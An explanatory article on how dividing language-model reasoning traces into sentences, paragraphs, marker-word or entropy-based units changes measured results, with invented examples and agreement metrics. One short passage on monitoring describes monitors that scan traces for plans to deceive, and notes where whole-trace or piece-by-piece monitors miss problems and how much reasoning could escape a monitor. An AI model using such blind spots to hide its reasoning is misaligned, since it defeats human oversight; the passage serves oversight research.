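# How the chosen unit of analysis changes conclusions about model reasoning traces

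## What is a reasoning trace, and why do researchers cut it into units?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before it gives its final answer. Many researchers call it a chain of thought. In it, the model may restate the problem, try a method, identify a mistake and start again. Researchers read traces to learn how models arrive at answers and to catch signs of misbehaviour, and developers use them in training. For much of this work, researchers cut the trace into pieces, such as sentences or paragraphs, then label, score, remove or count them. These pieces are the units of analysis. A segmentation is a division of the trace into consecutive units that do not overlap, and a segmenter is the rule or model that produces it.

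### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of a word. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query, the trace and the answer, and describe the writing as autoregressive, meaning that each new token depends on everything before it. Given a problem x, the model writes the trace as tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, then the answer. At each position t, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given x and r₁ to rₜ₋₁, then draws one token and adds it to the text. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same problem can produce different traces, and a small early difference can change everything after it.

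This procedure does not require the model to divide its text into steps. Some tokens happen to be full stops or line breaks, and Lee and Hockenmaier note that the layout of a trace depends heavily on the data developers used to fine-tune the model.

The start and end of the whole trace are much more clearly defined, because reasoning models write special markers around it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) lists the markers for three open models. For example, Qwen3-14B puts its trace between opening and closing "think" tags, while gpt-oss-20b writes its trace in a channel labelled "analysis" and then switches to one labelled "final". If the closing marker is missing, the run hit its length limit before the model had finished reasoning.

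Traces now commonly run to thousands of tokens. For *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American high-school mathematics contest, with five calls per problem under each of two request settings. In the calls where the model reasoned, the median was about 3,100 reasoning tokens under one setting and 3,400 under the other. Eleven of the 300 calls used at least half of the 64,000-token output limit. In *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening traces, 13% of ordinary runs on AIME 2025 ran until they hit a limit of 32,768 tokens.

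Users can also make traces longer or shorter by changing the model's effort setting. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on one suite of tests at five effort settings. The model produced 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, counting both answers and traces.

Moon could count the reasoning tokens but not read them, because Anthropic's records included their number and price without the text. Cutting a trace into units requires the text, which open models such as Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b provide.

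### From tokens to steps

Take a simple problem. A train covers 150 km in 2 hours. How far does it get in 5 hours at the same speed if it stands still for one of them? A model might write this trace:

> The train covers 150 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 75 km/h. At that speed, 5 hours gives 375 km.
>
> Wait, the question says the train stops for an hour.
>
> So it moves for 4 hours, and the distance is 300 km.

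| Unit | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The smallest piece the model writes | "Wait" |
| Clause | A group of words with its own verb | "so its speed is 75 km/h" |
| Sentence | Text up to a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark | "At that speed, 5 hours gives 375 km." |
| Paragraph | Text between blank lines | "Wait, the question says the train stops for an hour." |
| Semantic step | One move of reasoning, whatever its length | The correction, from "Wait" to "300 km" |

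A program can find tokens exactly, and it can find most sentences and paragraphs from punctuation and blank lines. Finding clauses requires some grammatical analysis. Finding semantic steps requires a judgement about meaning, which researchers make differently. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning, defines a step as the smallest piece with a single purpose, such as defining the task or raising an ethical concern. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), on mathematical problem-solving, uses a larger unit that combines a plan with its execution, and starts a new one only when the strategy changes. It groups short remarks such as "Wait" or "Let me check" with the text next to them. The train trace would probably be two units under the *SHAPE of Thinking* rules. Under the *SafeRBench* rules, it would be just as reasonable to count three, with the first calculation, the doubt and the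 new calculation as separate units.

*TRACES* (2026), which tags steps to stop a model's reasoning early, found no consensus in the literature on what a reasoning step is. Often the word means a paragraph, because the most common rule is the paragraph split, which cuts the trace at every blank line.

Social scientists faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. In content analysis, coders sort pieces of text into categories, and someone has to decide how big the pieces are. *Content Analysis*, a manual from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists six common choices: word, word sense, sentence, paragraph, theme and whole text. The manual treats the choice largely as a trade-off between having clear boundaries and having one idea per unit. A paragraph has clear boundaries but sometimes holds too many ideas for one label. A theme, the closest of the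 six to a semantic step, holds one idea by definition, but coders have to decide where it begins and ends, and they may do so inconsistently.

### What researchers do with the units

Lee and Hockenmaier found two meanings of **faithfulness** in the literature. Most often it means that a text is logically consistent with the query and with the steps before it. Here it means the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the model's answer. A trace with no logical errors may still be unfaithful in this sense if the model reached the answer in some other way and then generated an argument to fit it.

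To find out which parts of a trace affect the answer, researchers remove or alter parts and check whether the answer changes, since they cannot tell from reading alone. A part is necessary if the answer changes without it, and a few parts are sufficient if the model gives the same answer from them alone.

These tests also need units to keep the amount of computation manageable. *TRACE* (2026), a method for evaluating the arguments in traces and a different paper from *TRACES*, reports that traces from the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 tokens and 124 sentences in one experiment. Removing one unit at a time from a trace of that length, with one fresh run per removal, takes 2,773 runs if the unit is a token and 124 if it is a sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which estimates how much each part of a trace matters by perturbing it, splits traces into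 paragraphs and then merges neighbouring pieces until no trace has more than 100. Its stated reason is to limit computation, which is unrelated to where the model's reasoning divides.

**Monitoring.** A monitor is a person, a model or a probe (a small classifier that works on a model's internal activity) that examines traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to deceive the user. A monitor of the text can only catch what the model writes down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any trace. It recommends that AI companies track such scores as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without a monitor seeing it.

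A monitor that checks written reasoning can judge the whole trace at once and return a single verdict, or judge it piece by piece and raise an alarm at any piece. Neither is obviously safer. A single verdict can easily miss one revealing clause among thousands of tokens, while checking piece by piece can miss a problem spread across three paragraphs that each look harmless alone.

**Process reward models.** A reward model scores the output of another model, and developers use the scores to choose among candidate answers or as a signal in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, separate two kinds by what they score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response. A process reward model (PRM) gives one to every step:

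sᵢ = R(x, steps 1 to i−1, step i)

Here x is the problem, R is the reward model and sᵢ is the score of step i. Step scores are appealing because they show where a solution went wrong, which a single score for the whole solution can't do. Liu and colleagues warn that the scores can have different meanings, because some PRMs learn whether a step is correct in itself and others learn how likely it is to lead to the right final answer. A correct step may still belong to an approach that doesn't reach that answer. They also say that defining a step is one of the difficulties of building a PRM, because models lay out their text in such different ways. The text has to be divided into steps before a PRM can score them, whether or not its developers gave the division much thought.

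### Intervening, resampling and aggregating

Researchers intervene on a unit by changing it and observing what happens later in the trace. They can delete a sentence, swap a number in it or force the model to begin in a certain way. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changes an unusually small unit, the first token. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, most traces open with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Traces with different openings might differ in length only because they answer different questions, so the experiment forced each of the four openings on every question and compared the lengths. This separates the effect of the first token from that of the question.

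When a researcher deletes a sentence from a trace, it also matters what happens to the text after it. If the researcher keeps that text, the model may recover the deleted content from a later sentence that repeats it. If the model generates new text from the point of deletion, the experiment measures something different.

Resampling from a point means keeping the trace up to that point, discarding the rest and letting the model continue many times. The share of continuations that end in the right answer estimates the model's chance of success from there. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations succeed from the end of step 5, but only 4 of 16 from the end of step 6. The estimate drops from 0.75 to 0.25, which suggests that the error is in step 6. Liu and colleagues describe several PRMs whose training labels come from this method, which they call Monte Carlo estimation. One of them, StepWiser, scores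 each chunk by the relative change in the success rate. The segmentation determines where researchers measure this rate, so an error in the middle of a long step counts against the whole step.

Aggregation is the rule that turns many unit scores into one score for the trace. If the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the same four scores give an average of 0.8, a minimum of 0.5 and a product of about 0.36. Someone who thinks a solution is only as good as its worst step will prefer the minimum.

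### Reading, labelling and reporting

The phrase "unit of analysis" often covers three separate decisions: how much text the judge reads, which piece of text gets the label, and what unit the researcher reports results for. Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues (2020) point out in *How We Do Things With Words* that the last two can differ. Their example is a study of how newspapers explain income inequality. The question is about whole articles, but one article may blame globalisation, education and tax policy in turn, so coders do better to label sentences. Someone then has to combine the sentence labels into a statement about the article.

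The amount of text a judge reads is a further decision. Content analysts call the text around a labelled piece its context unit, and *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* describes it as the background a coder needs in order to classify the piece. The same arrangement turns up in work on traces. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models judge a long trace together, and the segmentation lets each of them cite a numbered step when it alleges a defect. Lee and Hockenmaier list three tasks that researchers set for such judges, and the tasks differ in what the judge reads and labels:

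| Task | The judge reads | The judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the reasoning is correct | The entire trace | The entire trace |
| Find the first error | The entire trace | One step |
| Decide whether a given step is correct | The query and the steps up to that one | One step |

Researchers still have to choose how to report the outcome. If five out of ten 20-step traces contain one faulty step each, a researcher can truthfully write that 2.5% of the steps are faulty or that half the traces are. The model sounds reliable if readers see the first figure, but not if they see the second.

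The reporting unit also determines how much evidence there is. Moon made 150 calls under each setting, five per problem, but counted only 30 independent observations because repeated calls on the same problem are not independent. The 124 sentences in the trace are not independent either, since they all come from one attempt at one problem and each depends on those before it.

The central question about any finding that rests on units is whether it reflects the model or the way the trace was divided. In the imaginary example, merging the steps in pairs would double the rate of faulty steps to 5%, while the model's text would stay the same and the share of faulty traces would remain one half.

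In a second experiment, *TRACE* reports average trace lengths for DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B's traces have a third more tokens than DeepSeek-R1's (5,199 against 3,903) but only about a fifth as many sentences (40 against 197). These averages could mean that QwQ-32B writes sentences of about 130 tokens, or that the program that counted sentences missed most of the breaks in its text.

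## How are traces split, and why do the splitting rules disagree?

Most segmenters need only a few lines of code or a short prompt, yet they can return very different lists of units from the same trace. To compare them, take an invented passage in which a model works out the area of a square picture and then remembers its frame:

> First find the area. The side is 3.5 cm, so
>
> A = 3.5² = 12.25.
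>
> Wait, the frame adds 1 cm, so the side is 4.5 cm. So A = 4.5² = 20.25.
>
> The area is 20.25 cm².

The passage has four paragraphs and five sentences. The second sentence runs across a blank line because the model put its formula on a separate line. The third paragraph contains two sentences.

*TRACES* sorts existing methods into four groups: splitting at tokens or sentences, splitting at paragraphs, splitting while the model is writing (with special tags or by tracking its uncertainty), and asking a language model to split the trace. It criticizes all of these except the paragraph split, which it adopts because most recent work does. Many studies also split at marker words such as "Wait", which *TRACES* does not list.

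### Blank lines and sentence ends

The paragraph split needs only the text. It returns four units for the passage, gives the same result every time, and works while the model is still writing.

The usual defence of splitting at blank lines is that models put them where one part of the reasoning ends. *ETR* (2026), which trains models to write shorter traces, describes its paragraphs as coherent sub-steps for this reason. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites PRM800K, a dataset in which people graded the steps of mathematical solutions, as a sign that paragraph boundaries often match changes of subgoal. The grading is weak evidence for this, because newlines had already separated the steps, so the grades do not show where the graders would have split the text. The paper acknowledges that direct tests of segmentation rules are rare.

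*Reasoning Jury* lists places where the rule goes wrong. A blank line can fall in the middle of a program, a list of cases or a derivation that runs over several lines. Some models separate their steps with single newlines, so the rule misses those steps. In the passage, the rule separates "The side is 3.5 cm, so" from the formula that completes it.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that paragraphs were often too small to be steps, because models use blank lines for layout within a single formula or argument. In *TRACES*, the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 469 paragraphs per trace on AIME problems, with about 28 tokens in each. These paragraphs are not much longer than the sentences in the DeepSeek-R1 traces from *TRACE*'s first experiment, which averaged about 22 tokens.

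*Reasoning Jury* therefore cuts at a blank line only if a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes just before it. This joins the first two paragraphs of the passage and leaves three units. The rule would also join any paragraph ending in a colon or a bare formula to the next one.

A sentence splitter also needs only the text. A naive one that cuts at every full stop returns twelve pieces from the passage, because it also cuts all seven decimals, producing pieces such as "5 cm, so A = 3". Better splitters recognise decimals and return five units, or six if they treat a blank line as the end of a sentence. They find few boundaries in code and columns of equations, which may contain no full stops. *TRACES* objects that a step in mathematics often takes several sentences. A sentence can also be less than a step, as when "First find the area" announces a calculation without doing any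 of it.

### Marker words

A marker-word segmenter starts a new unit at each word on a list of words that tend to open a new move, such as "Wait", "So" and "However". Small details of the program, such as how it treats capitals, can change the number of units. If the list contains "wait" and "so", a program that matches only capitalised words cuts the passage before "Wait" and before "So A", which makes three units. If the program ignores capitals, it also cuts at the two lower-case uses of "so", which makes five.

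*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser of this kind to turn traces into graphs of linked steps. The parser ignores capitals and merges any piece shorter than 100 characters with the one after it. The whole passage has only about 150 characters, which is too short for two such units. If the parser kept merging until no short piece was left, the passage would become a single unit containing both the mistake and its correction.

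*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a study of redundancy in traces, cuts traces at blank lines, then cuts long paragraphs again at sentence ends next to one of 14 connectors, and merges any piece of fewer than 12 words into the one before. In the passage, the formula joins the first paragraph and the closing sentence joins the third, which leaves two units, the first attempt and the correction. Many readers would probably cut the passage in the same place, although the program merges pieces based on word count.

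The right list of markers depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues split traces at blank lines, counted the first word of every block, and hand-picked the frequent words that seemed to open a new step. They then merged the blocks that fell between these words. "So" and "but" were common in all three model families they studied. "Therefore" was common in DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 but less so in GPT-OSS, which often opens a step with "need", as in "Need to compute". They made a separate list for each family. Under this method, the passage has two units if the list includes both "First" and "Wait", but only one if the list leaves out "Wait".

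This complicates comparisons between models, because a shared list yields more steps for the models whose habits it fits, and separate lists apply a different rule to each model.

### Prompted language models

A researcher can instead ask a language model to split the trace into steps. In principle the model can use the meaning of the text, which punctuation rules ignore, but where it splits the trace depends a lot on the prompt.

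*AbductionBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from evidence to explanation, tells the segmenter to keep any divisions the trace already has, such as numbered items, words like "First" and "Next", and paragraphs that each hold one move. The segmenter should cut at each "inferential move" only if the trace has no such divisions. For the passage, it would have to decide whether the paragraphs count as divisions, and it could reasonably arrive at either four units or two.

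*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to split traces into steps. The prompt requires the steps to reproduce the trace character for character when joined, but leaves the size of each step to GPT-5.4.

That freedom matters for their result. They compared a base model with a version they had trained further, using problems from AIME 2025. The two had similar numbers of steps per trace, but the trained model used about 35% fewer tokens per step in its correct responses. They concluded that training had taught it to express each step more concisely. But its outputs on the same problems were also about 32% shorter overall. If GPT-5.4 tends to divide any solution to a given problem into a similar number of steps, regardless of the solution's length, tokens per step would fall by about that much automatically. The prompt also allows GPT-5.4 to return only the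 beginning of a trace if the whole does not fit in one response, which would undercount the steps of the longest traces.

*Reasoning Jury* rejects model segmenters because they can cut the same trace differently on a second run and can change the text as they copy it. A changed piece no longer matches any stretch of the trace, so a researcher cannot delete it or resample from its end. A program can detect such changes by joining the pieces and comparing the result with the original. This check is impossible with the prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which forbids summarising but has the segmenter replace each step's text with a description of "what the model is doing in this exact moment".

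### Peaks in uncertainty

Some segmenters use the model's probabilities to find the cuts. If p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at position t, the entropy there is

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token, and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The hope is that peaks mark points where the reasoning could go several ways.

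Some evidence suggests that an entropy segmenter would often cut a trace where a marker-word segmenter does. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found high entropy at only a small minority of tokens, which it calls forking tokens, and low entropy in word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found many instances of "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check" among the top 5% of tokens by entropy in each trace.

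Other results are less encouraging. *ARES* (2025) reports that punctuation and function words ("the", "of") often dominate single-token entropy, while "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even at a major turn in the argument. *ARES* gets better results by averaging over a short window of tokens, but windows of 16 to 32 tokens dilute the signal. *ETR* attributes most token-level changes in entropy to word choice. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this literature and finds no consensus on what entropy captures in a trace. A peak might mark a real fork in the reasoning or only mean that the model is unsure.

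The settings of these segmenters also partly determine the result. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) cuts the trace where the probability of the token the model drew falls below a threshold, which is set so that a chosen proportion of tokens falls below it. The researcher therefore chooses roughly how many cuts there will be, and the model's confidence determines only where they go. *EntroCoT* (2026) divides the trace into thirds and picks high-entropy positions that are far apart, which spreads out the cuts even if most of the uncertainty is in one place.

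*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) had to filter out candidate cuts at digits and single characters, where the probability is often low for unrelated reasons. In training, confidence-based cuts gave an accuracy of 64.91% with 3,415 tokens per response, while keyword cuts gave 64.72% with 3,477. The paper counts this in favour of confidence-based cuts, but a difference of 0.19 points is too small to show which method is better.

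These methods need the probabilities the model assigned as it wrote, so they can't be applied to the text of the passage alone. Suppose the model was least certain at "Wait" and at "frame", where it could have named something else to doubt. A segmenter that cut before each of these words would return three units, and the middle one would be "Wait, the". *TRACES* reports a similar problem in real traces, where entropy-based cuts often split a step between its equations.

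### Tags that the model writes

A prompt can also tell the model to write a special tag at the start of each step, and a program then splits the trace at the tags. *TRACES* describes this method as unreliable, because models have not been trained to place such tags, and wasteful, because the tags add tokens. *StepWiser* addresses the unreliability by training the model to divide its own reasoning.

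The instruction may also change the reasoning. To get a tagged version of the passage, a researcher would have to ask the model to solve the problem again, and it might not make the same mistake.

The table shows what the text-based rules do to the passage.

| Segmenter | Units | Cuts come after |
|---|---|---|
| Every full stop | 12 | Each sentence, and inside each decimal |
| Sentences | 5 | "area.", "12.25.", "4.5 cm.", "20.25." |
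| "Wait" and "so", ignoring capitals | 5 | "3.5 cm,", "12.25.", "1 cm,", "4.5 cm." |
| Paragraphs | 4 | "so", "12.25.", "20.25." |
| Blank lines after sentence ends | 3 | "12.25.", "20.25." |
| "Wait" and "So", capitalised only | 3 | "12.25.", "4.5 cm." |
| Blank lines and connectors, at least 12 words | 2 | "12.25." |
| Marker words, at least 100 characters | 1 | No cuts |

Every rule that splits the passage cuts it before "Wait". Rules can produce the same number of units and still cut in different places. Splitting by sentence and splitting at marker words, ignoring case, both produce five units, but only two of their four cuts match.

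### Layout, minimum lengths and caps

The rules would disagree less if all models laid out their text in the same way. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that layout depends on training data, and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are a clear example. Banfi and colleagues explain that these models learned to reason only by imitating about 800,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. A model trained this way copies its teacher's paragraphing and common openings along with its reasoning. Banfi and colleagues suggest that marker words stay consistent across questions and datasets for a similar reason. A blank line or a "Wait" may therefore reflect the training data more than the end of a step.

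Splitting rules also differ in how they merge short pieces. Banfi and colleagues merge a short piece into the piece that follows, while *How Much Thinking is Enough?* merges it into the piece before. A remark such as "Wait, that's wrong" therefore joins the new calculation under the first rule and the mistake under the second. If someone then labels each unit as correct or faulty, the direction of the merge could change the labels.

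A cap on the number of units per trace can make unit size vary within a single study. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* allows at most 100 units per trace and merges paragraphs as evenly as possible to stay within that limit. A trace of 90 paragraphs has 90 units of one paragraph each, while a trace of 469 paragraphs has 69 units of five paragraphs and 31 units of four. The units are largest in the longest traces, which often come from the hardest problems. The paper also splits the questions by sentence in two mathematics datasets and by newline in its multiple-choice datasets.

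A study can also keep all its units but test only some of them. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* looks for the earliest step at which the model can give the right answer. In traces of more than 30 steps, it tests about 30 evenly spaced steps, so in a 60-step trace it tests about every second step.

Together, these choices can greatly change the step count. *TRACES* reports an average of 187 steps per trace for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using the paragraph split. Banfi and colleagues counted an average of 62 for the 7B version of the model on the larger GPQA set, using marker words and a minimum length. The models and questions also differ, so the splitting rules may not explain the whole gap. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the larger model reasons in three times as many steps.

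### When the trace is hidden

Some products show only a summary of the trace. *TRACES* left out OpenAI's o3 for this reason. A summary of the passage might be "Calculated the area with the frame included: 20.25 cm²," which is a single sentence with no mistake in it. Splitting the summary would show how the summary divides the work, which may be quite different from how the trace divides it.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *MM-THEBench*, a benchmark that compares a model's reasoning about images and videos with reference steps that people have checked. For ten models, they used the traces that the models or their interfaces provided. For GPT-5, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models, they asked for step-by-step reasoning in the answer and treated it as an approximation of the hidden trace. They used another model, Qwen3-32B, to split both kinds of text into steps.

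On the image questions, 33% to 40% of the steps from the four hidden-trace models matched the reference, against 17% to 26% for the other ten. At least part of this gap probably comes from comparing explanations written for a reader with traces. Such explanations usually leave out the false starts and repeated checks that fill a trace, which count as steps that do not match. A higher match rate also does not necessarily mean better reasoning, since the model with the most correct answers, Qwen3-VL-235B, was one of the other ten and only 23% of its steps matched.

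### Checking a parser against another segmenter

In November 2026, Banfi and colleagues published a test of their marker-word parser. They ran it on 545 traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for GPQA questions and compared its units with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation. Of the parser's units, 91.5% matched. Another 8.4% were undersplit, meaning the parser kept together text that GPT-5 Mini separated, and fewer than 0.1% were oversplit. At most one unit in twenty was wrong in 79.3% of the traces, but more than one in ten was wrong in another 13.3%.

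Almost all the parser's errors go in one direction, as expected, because it merges short pieces. Its units are somewhat larger than GPT-5 Mini's, so it finds fewer steps in the same trace.

The 91.5% measures agreement between two segmenters, not accuracy, because GPT-5 Mini's cuts are themselves a model's choice and another model might have cut the traces differently. The two segmenters are also not independent, because the researchers used GPT-5 Mini to help pick the marker words. The test covers only one model's answers to science questions. Banfi and colleagues did not test code, but they argue that the parser remains reliable for mathematics because models surround their derivations with prose that contains the same markers.

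Before settling on marker words, they tried to find boundaries with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They tried several ways of grouping neighbouring sentences, but none gave boundaries stable enough to use. The groups often followed sentence length and recurring marker words more than the content of the reasoning. They think this happened because the problem is underdetermined. Two neighbouring sentences may be separate steps or parts of one calculation, or one may only link other steps.

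### Measuring agreement between segmentations

The simplest measure that treats both segmentations alike is boundary F1:

F1 = 2 × shared cuts / (cuts in the first + cuts in the second)

It ignores the start and end of the text, where every segmentation agrees. The paragraph and sentence cuts in the passage fall in five places:

| Place | Cut comes after | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
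| 1 | "area." | Cut | No cut |
| 2 | "so" | No cut | Cut |
| 3 | "12.25." | Cut | Cut |
| 4 | "4.5 cm." | Cut | No cut |
| 5 | "20.25." (third paragraph) | Cut | Cut |

Splitting by sentence produces four cuts and splitting by paragraph produces three, with two cuts in common. The F1 score between the two sets of cuts is therefore 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

Whether 0.57 is good depends on how much agreement chance would produce. Three cuts placed at random among these five places would match an average of 2.4 sentence cuts, for an F1 of 0.69, so by that standard the two rules agree less than they would by chance. But if a cut could fall between any two of the passage's 38 words, random placement would give an F1 of only about 0.09, and 0.57 would be far above chance. Correcting for chance therefore requires deciding where a cut could have gone.

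Boundary F1 also treats a near miss as a complete miss, even when two cuts are only one token apart. *AdaptiveStep* first describes an uncertain token as a possible start of a new step, but its formal definition puts that token at the end of the previous step. Two programs, one following each description, would produce almost identical units but share hardly any cuts.

WindowDiff, which Lev Pevzner and Marti Hearst proposed in 2002 for dividing texts by topic, is more forgiving. It slides a window along the text and counts how many cuts each segmentation has inside it. The score is the share of window positions at which the counts differ, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the worst score. A window that covers two of the five places in the passage has four positions:

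| Places in the window | Sentence cuts | Paragraph cuts | Do the counts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. At the first position, a cut after "area." and a cut after "so" count as the same, which shows the tolerance for near misses. With a window of three places, only one position in three differs, and the score falls to 0.33. Researchers usually set the window to half the average length of a unit in the reference segmentation, so a WindowDiff score means little unless they also report that length.

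Many studies of traces report agreement on labels, which is separate from agreement on where steps begin and end. *TRACES* had GPT-4o-mini label the same 1,000 steps five times and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Every run received the same steps, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement on step boundaries.

Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing covers cases where coders choose the boundaries themselves. Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, developed it from his more general alpha coefficient:

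α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. In the original version, the disagreement between two overlapping units is the squared distance between their starts plus the squared distance between their ends. Suppose two coders mark the correction in the passage. Both start at "Wait", but one stops at the end of the third paragraph and the other includes the five-word closing sentence. Their disagreement is 0² + 5² = 25. If the second coder had stopped 50 words after the first instead of five, it would have been 2,500. Krippendorff designed the measure for coders who mark some stretches of a text and leave the rest blank, so it suits tasks such as finding every place where a model corrects itself.

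## How can a result change when only the unit changes?

Dividing the same trace into different units can change many of the numbers that describe it, even though the model's reasoning hasn't changed. A scale effect is a change in a result caused by using more or fewer units. A boundary effect is a change caused by moving the cuts while keeping the number of units about the same. Switching segmenters usually causes both. Small invented examples are enough to show how each effect arises.

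### Shares and their denominators

In the passage about the framed picture, the first calculation is wrong because it leaves out the frame. The mistake is in one of the five sentences, "The side is 3.5 cm, so A = 3.5² = 12.25." If the unit is the sentence, 20% of the units contain an error. If the unit is the paragraph, the figure is 50%, because the blank line after "so" splits that sentence across two of the four paragraphs.

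This is mainly a boundary effect. One faulty unit out of four would be 25%, so having fewer units explains only 5 of the 30 percentage points. The other 25 come from the cut in the middle of the faulty sentence.

| Segmenter | Units | Units with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Paragraphs | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Blank lines after sentence ends | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Blank lines and connectors, at least 12 words | 2 | 1 | 50% |
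| Marker words, at least 100 characters | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Larger units can also lower the share of faulty units. Joining the first two paragraphs lowers it from 50% to 33%, because two faulty units become one. The effect depends on whether the errors are next to each other and where the unit boundaries fall.

Suppose a trace has 20 sentences, and sentences 3, 4, 11 and 12 are wrong. Merging the sentences in pairs from the start gives ten units. Two of them contain an error, so the share stays at 20%. Now let the first unit hold one sentence and the last hold three, with pairs in between. There are still ten units, but each pair of errors is now split between two units, so four units contain an error and the share rises to 40% purely because the boundaries moved.

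### Effects that cancel inside a unit

Resampling estimates the model's chance of a correct answer at each cut. Let p₀ be the chance before the first unit and pₖ the chance after unit k. The effect of unit k is pₖ − pₖ₋₁.

Suppose the chance starts at 0.30 and moves to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.70 over three sentences. The changes are +0.30, −0.25 and +0.35.

| Units | Changes | Net change | Sum of absolute changes | Units that move the chance by at least 0.2 |
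|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | +0.30, −0.25, +0.35 | +0.40 | 0.90 | 3 |
| First two merged | +0.05, +0.35 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Last two merged | +0.30, +0.10 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The net change is the same in every row because the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the last chance minus the first. The sum of absolute changes falls by more than half after either merge. A study would find three influential units in this trace if it used sentences, but one if it used larger units.

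Although both merged versions have two units, the influential unit also differs between them. It is the last sentence in the first version and the first sentence in the second.

Finer cuts can never lower the absolute sum. Take a unit that runs from position i to position j, and add a cut at position k between them. The triangle inequality gives

|pⱼ − pᵢ| ≤ |pₖ − pᵢ| + |pⱼ − pₖ|

The two sides are equal only if pₖ lies between pᵢ and pⱼ or equals one of them, that is, if the two parts do not change p in opposite directions. The same holds for every further cut. But this guarantee applies only to segmentations made by adding cuts to an existing one. It does not apply to the sentences and paragraphs of the picture passage, because one paragraph cut falls inside a sentence.

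The number of influential units can change when sentences are grouped into paragraphs. Two sentences that each add 0.15 both miss a threshold of 0.2, but the paragraph that contains them adds 0.30 and passes.

Sampling error also increases the absolute sum. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 throughout a trace, so no unit has any effect, and a researcher estimates it from 16 continuations at each cut. Neighbouring estimates will differ by about 0.14 on average from sampling error alone. These differences add up to about 17 over 124 sentences and about 2.8 over 20 paragraphs. A researcher who compared the two sums could easily conclude that sentences matter more than paragraphs, even though neither has any effect in this trace.

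### Repetition and necessity

If the rest of the text stays in place, repetition can hide the effect of a deletion, depending on the unit. The picture passage gives the correct area twice, in "So A = 4.5² = 20.25" and in the closing sentence. Suppose the model answers with the last area in its trace. Deleting either sentence then doesn't change the answer, because the other still gives 20.25. Deleting any single paragraph doesn't change it either.

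The segmenter that requires at least 12 words per unit puts both statements into its second unit. Deleting that unit leaves only 12.25, and the answer changes. The same trace therefore has no necessary units when split into five sentences or four paragraphs, but has one when split into two larger units. A researcher who tested only sentences might conclude that the model did not need its correction, even though the answer depends on it.

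The opposite happens when the model needs two facts together. Suppose an answer requires a speed and a time, each given in only one sentence, and the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.8 to 0 if either sentence is missing. Deleting each sentence separately gives two effects of 0.8, which add up to 1.6, while deleting both at once gives an effect of only 0.8.

Unlike resampling effects, deletion effects therefore do not add up to a fixed total. A researcher cannot work out the effect of deleting a paragraph from the effects of deleting its sentences.

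### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied the same problem since the 1930s. Census tables usually report figures for areas whose borders officials could have drawn differently. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, explains that the same analysis tends to give inconsistent results when the borders change. He separates a scale effect, which comes from merging or subdividing areas, from a zoning effect, which comes from redrawing them while keeping their number roughly constant. The zoning effect corresponds to the boundary effect in traces.

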